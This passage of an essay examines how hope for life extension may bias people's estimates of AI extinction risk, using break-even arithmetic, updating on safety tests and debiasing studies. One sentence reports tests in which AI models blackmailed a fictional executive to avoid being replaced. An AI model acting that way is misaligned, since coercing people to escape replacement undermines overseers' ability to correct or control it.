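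Recording the acceptable risk also helps, since people can change it as easily as the estimate. Barnett partly does this by saying he would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. His threshold could therefore lie anywhere from 0.1 to 10 points per year of delay, a hundredfold range that probably includes the most contested policies. By the earlier arithmetic, a selfish person facing the world's average death rate should start accepting delay at about 0.6 points per year. Barnett calls the probability of extinction "very low" without giving a figure, so readers can't check whether he later changes his estimate.

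If many people recorded both their estimate of the risk and their break-even risk, researchers could check whether estimates bunch just below the break-even point. Among people whose break-even risk is near 30%, unbiased estimates should not fall just below 30% much more often than just above it. Researchers would have to recruit people before they had taken a side, since supporters and opponents are already sorted by whether their estimates fall below or above their break-even risk.

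### Look as hard at the alternatives

Wood lists the reasons people give for thinking that ordinary science can't defeat ageing. Nobody has reached 120 this century, and eating less, which researchers have known about since the 1930s, is still the best way to lengthen the lives of normal middle-aged mice. These are fair points, but a person who rejects medicine because of its poor record should also consider that superintelligence has no record.

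Barnett has examined one alternative, AI built only for medicine, and rejects it because medical progress needs a lot besides research. In a comment under his post, he argues that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI machines, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale plants for liquefying helium. He thinks general-purpose AI could speed up all of this and narrow medical AI couldn't. But slow infrastructure could also delay a superintelligence's cures, as clinical trials could.

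A small change in Paul's alternatives is enough to make the bet a bad one for him. Suppose ordinary medicine has a 25% chance of giving him ten extra years. Refusing the bet is then worth 16.5 years to him instead of 14, and his break-even risk falls from 30% to 17.5%, which is below even his hopeful estimate of 20%. To justify the bet at that estimate, he has to believe that the chance of those extra years is under 20%. If he spent a month on AI papers and five minutes on this question, he hasn't examined the bet carefully, however well he read the papers. The same goes for brain preservation. Opponents of the bet should check their estimates too, since they have a motive to exaggerate what ordinary medicine will achieve.

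### Take the bet at age 20

The selfish 80-year-old described earlier can accept a risk of up to 26%. At 20, with about 60 years left and the same impatience and doubts, he could have accepted only about 5%. If he thinks the risk is 15%, he wants a bet he would have refused at 20.

He has less to lose now, so this doesn't show that he is biased. But it counts against him if he defends the launch as good for everyone alive. This is therefore a good test of whether someone's stated reason is the real one, though it doesn't reliably show whether they have judged the danger fairly.

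To test his judgement, he should imagine someone else relying on the same evidence. Suppose his 20-year-old granddaughter asks him how dangerous a launch would be so that she can decide whether to support one. If he would tell her the risk is 30%, he shouldn't use 15% for himself. If he wants to leave her a margin for error, he can advise her to accept less risk rather than give her a higher estimate.

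### Let the evidence move both ways

Suppose Paul, still at 40%, is waiting for the results of a safety test that he thinks the system has an 80% chance of passing. If a pass would lower his estimate to 30%, a failure has to raise it to 80%, because his estimates after the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to his current one (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%). If he already plans to blame any failure on the artificial set-up and stay at 40%, that average falls to 32%, which means he expects the test to make him more hopeful whether or not the system is safe.

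Barnett treats the good behaviour of current models as evidence that developers are succeeding, which is reasonable as long as he also counts bad behaviour as evidence against their success. Harris cites tests in which models blackmailed an executive of a fictional company to avoid being replaced, so he should also let good behaviour lower his concern. Both can give some results more weight than others, but they have to decide how much weight each kind of test deserves before they see the results.

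In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot" if models advanced by a few years while the techniques for controlling them stayed as they were. That is more useful than a general promise to follow the evidence, because he named something that would change his mind. But he didn't say how to measure whether the techniques had kept up, and a developer who wanted to continue could nearly always point to some improvement.

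A past change of mind is weaker evidence of unbiased reasoning than it looks. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible before he decided that making it safe would take separate work. To his credit, he gave up a conclusion he had presumably liked, but that was long ago, and he has since built a career on the opposite one.

### Remedies and where they fail

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to reduce their bias much. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, returned to the capital punishment experiment in which people had judged an unwelcome study more harshly. Asking participants to be as objective as possible made little difference. Their bias fell much more when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

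Paul could do this with every flaw he finds. If a pessimistic paper relies on a small experiment, he could ask whether that would have bothered him in a reassuring one. The method can correct how he judges the papers he has found, but he won't learn from it which papers he never looked for, or that he stopped reading as soon as he felt better.

Paul would also do better to list two or three plausible routes to catastrophe than ten. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that the alternatives were weak. If Paul struggles to think of a tenth route, he may end up more confident that catastrophe won't happen.

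Outside forecasters don't have jobs or reputations in AI to protect. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on short-range questions gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts' median was 3%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so the figures are out of date, but the failure to agree is still discouraging. A good record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to extinction, and nobody can build up a record on extinction itself. Outside forecasters are also mortal, so they can still be swayed by the hope of a cure even without a career motive.

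Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this, they gave more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little. If AI executives announced that they hoped to live for centuries, listeners would also not know how much to discount what they said.

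Rules that remove a conflict of interest work better than rules that reveal it. A company can require the people who judge whether a system is safe to own no shares in it, and can keep them separate from the people who decide when to launch, but it can't remove the conflict that comes from being mortal. It could choose some judges who are 25 and some who are 75, have each write down an estimate of the risk before they talk to one another, and see whether the older ones give lower estimates. With a dozen judges, only a very large gap would be good evidence that age affects the estimates.
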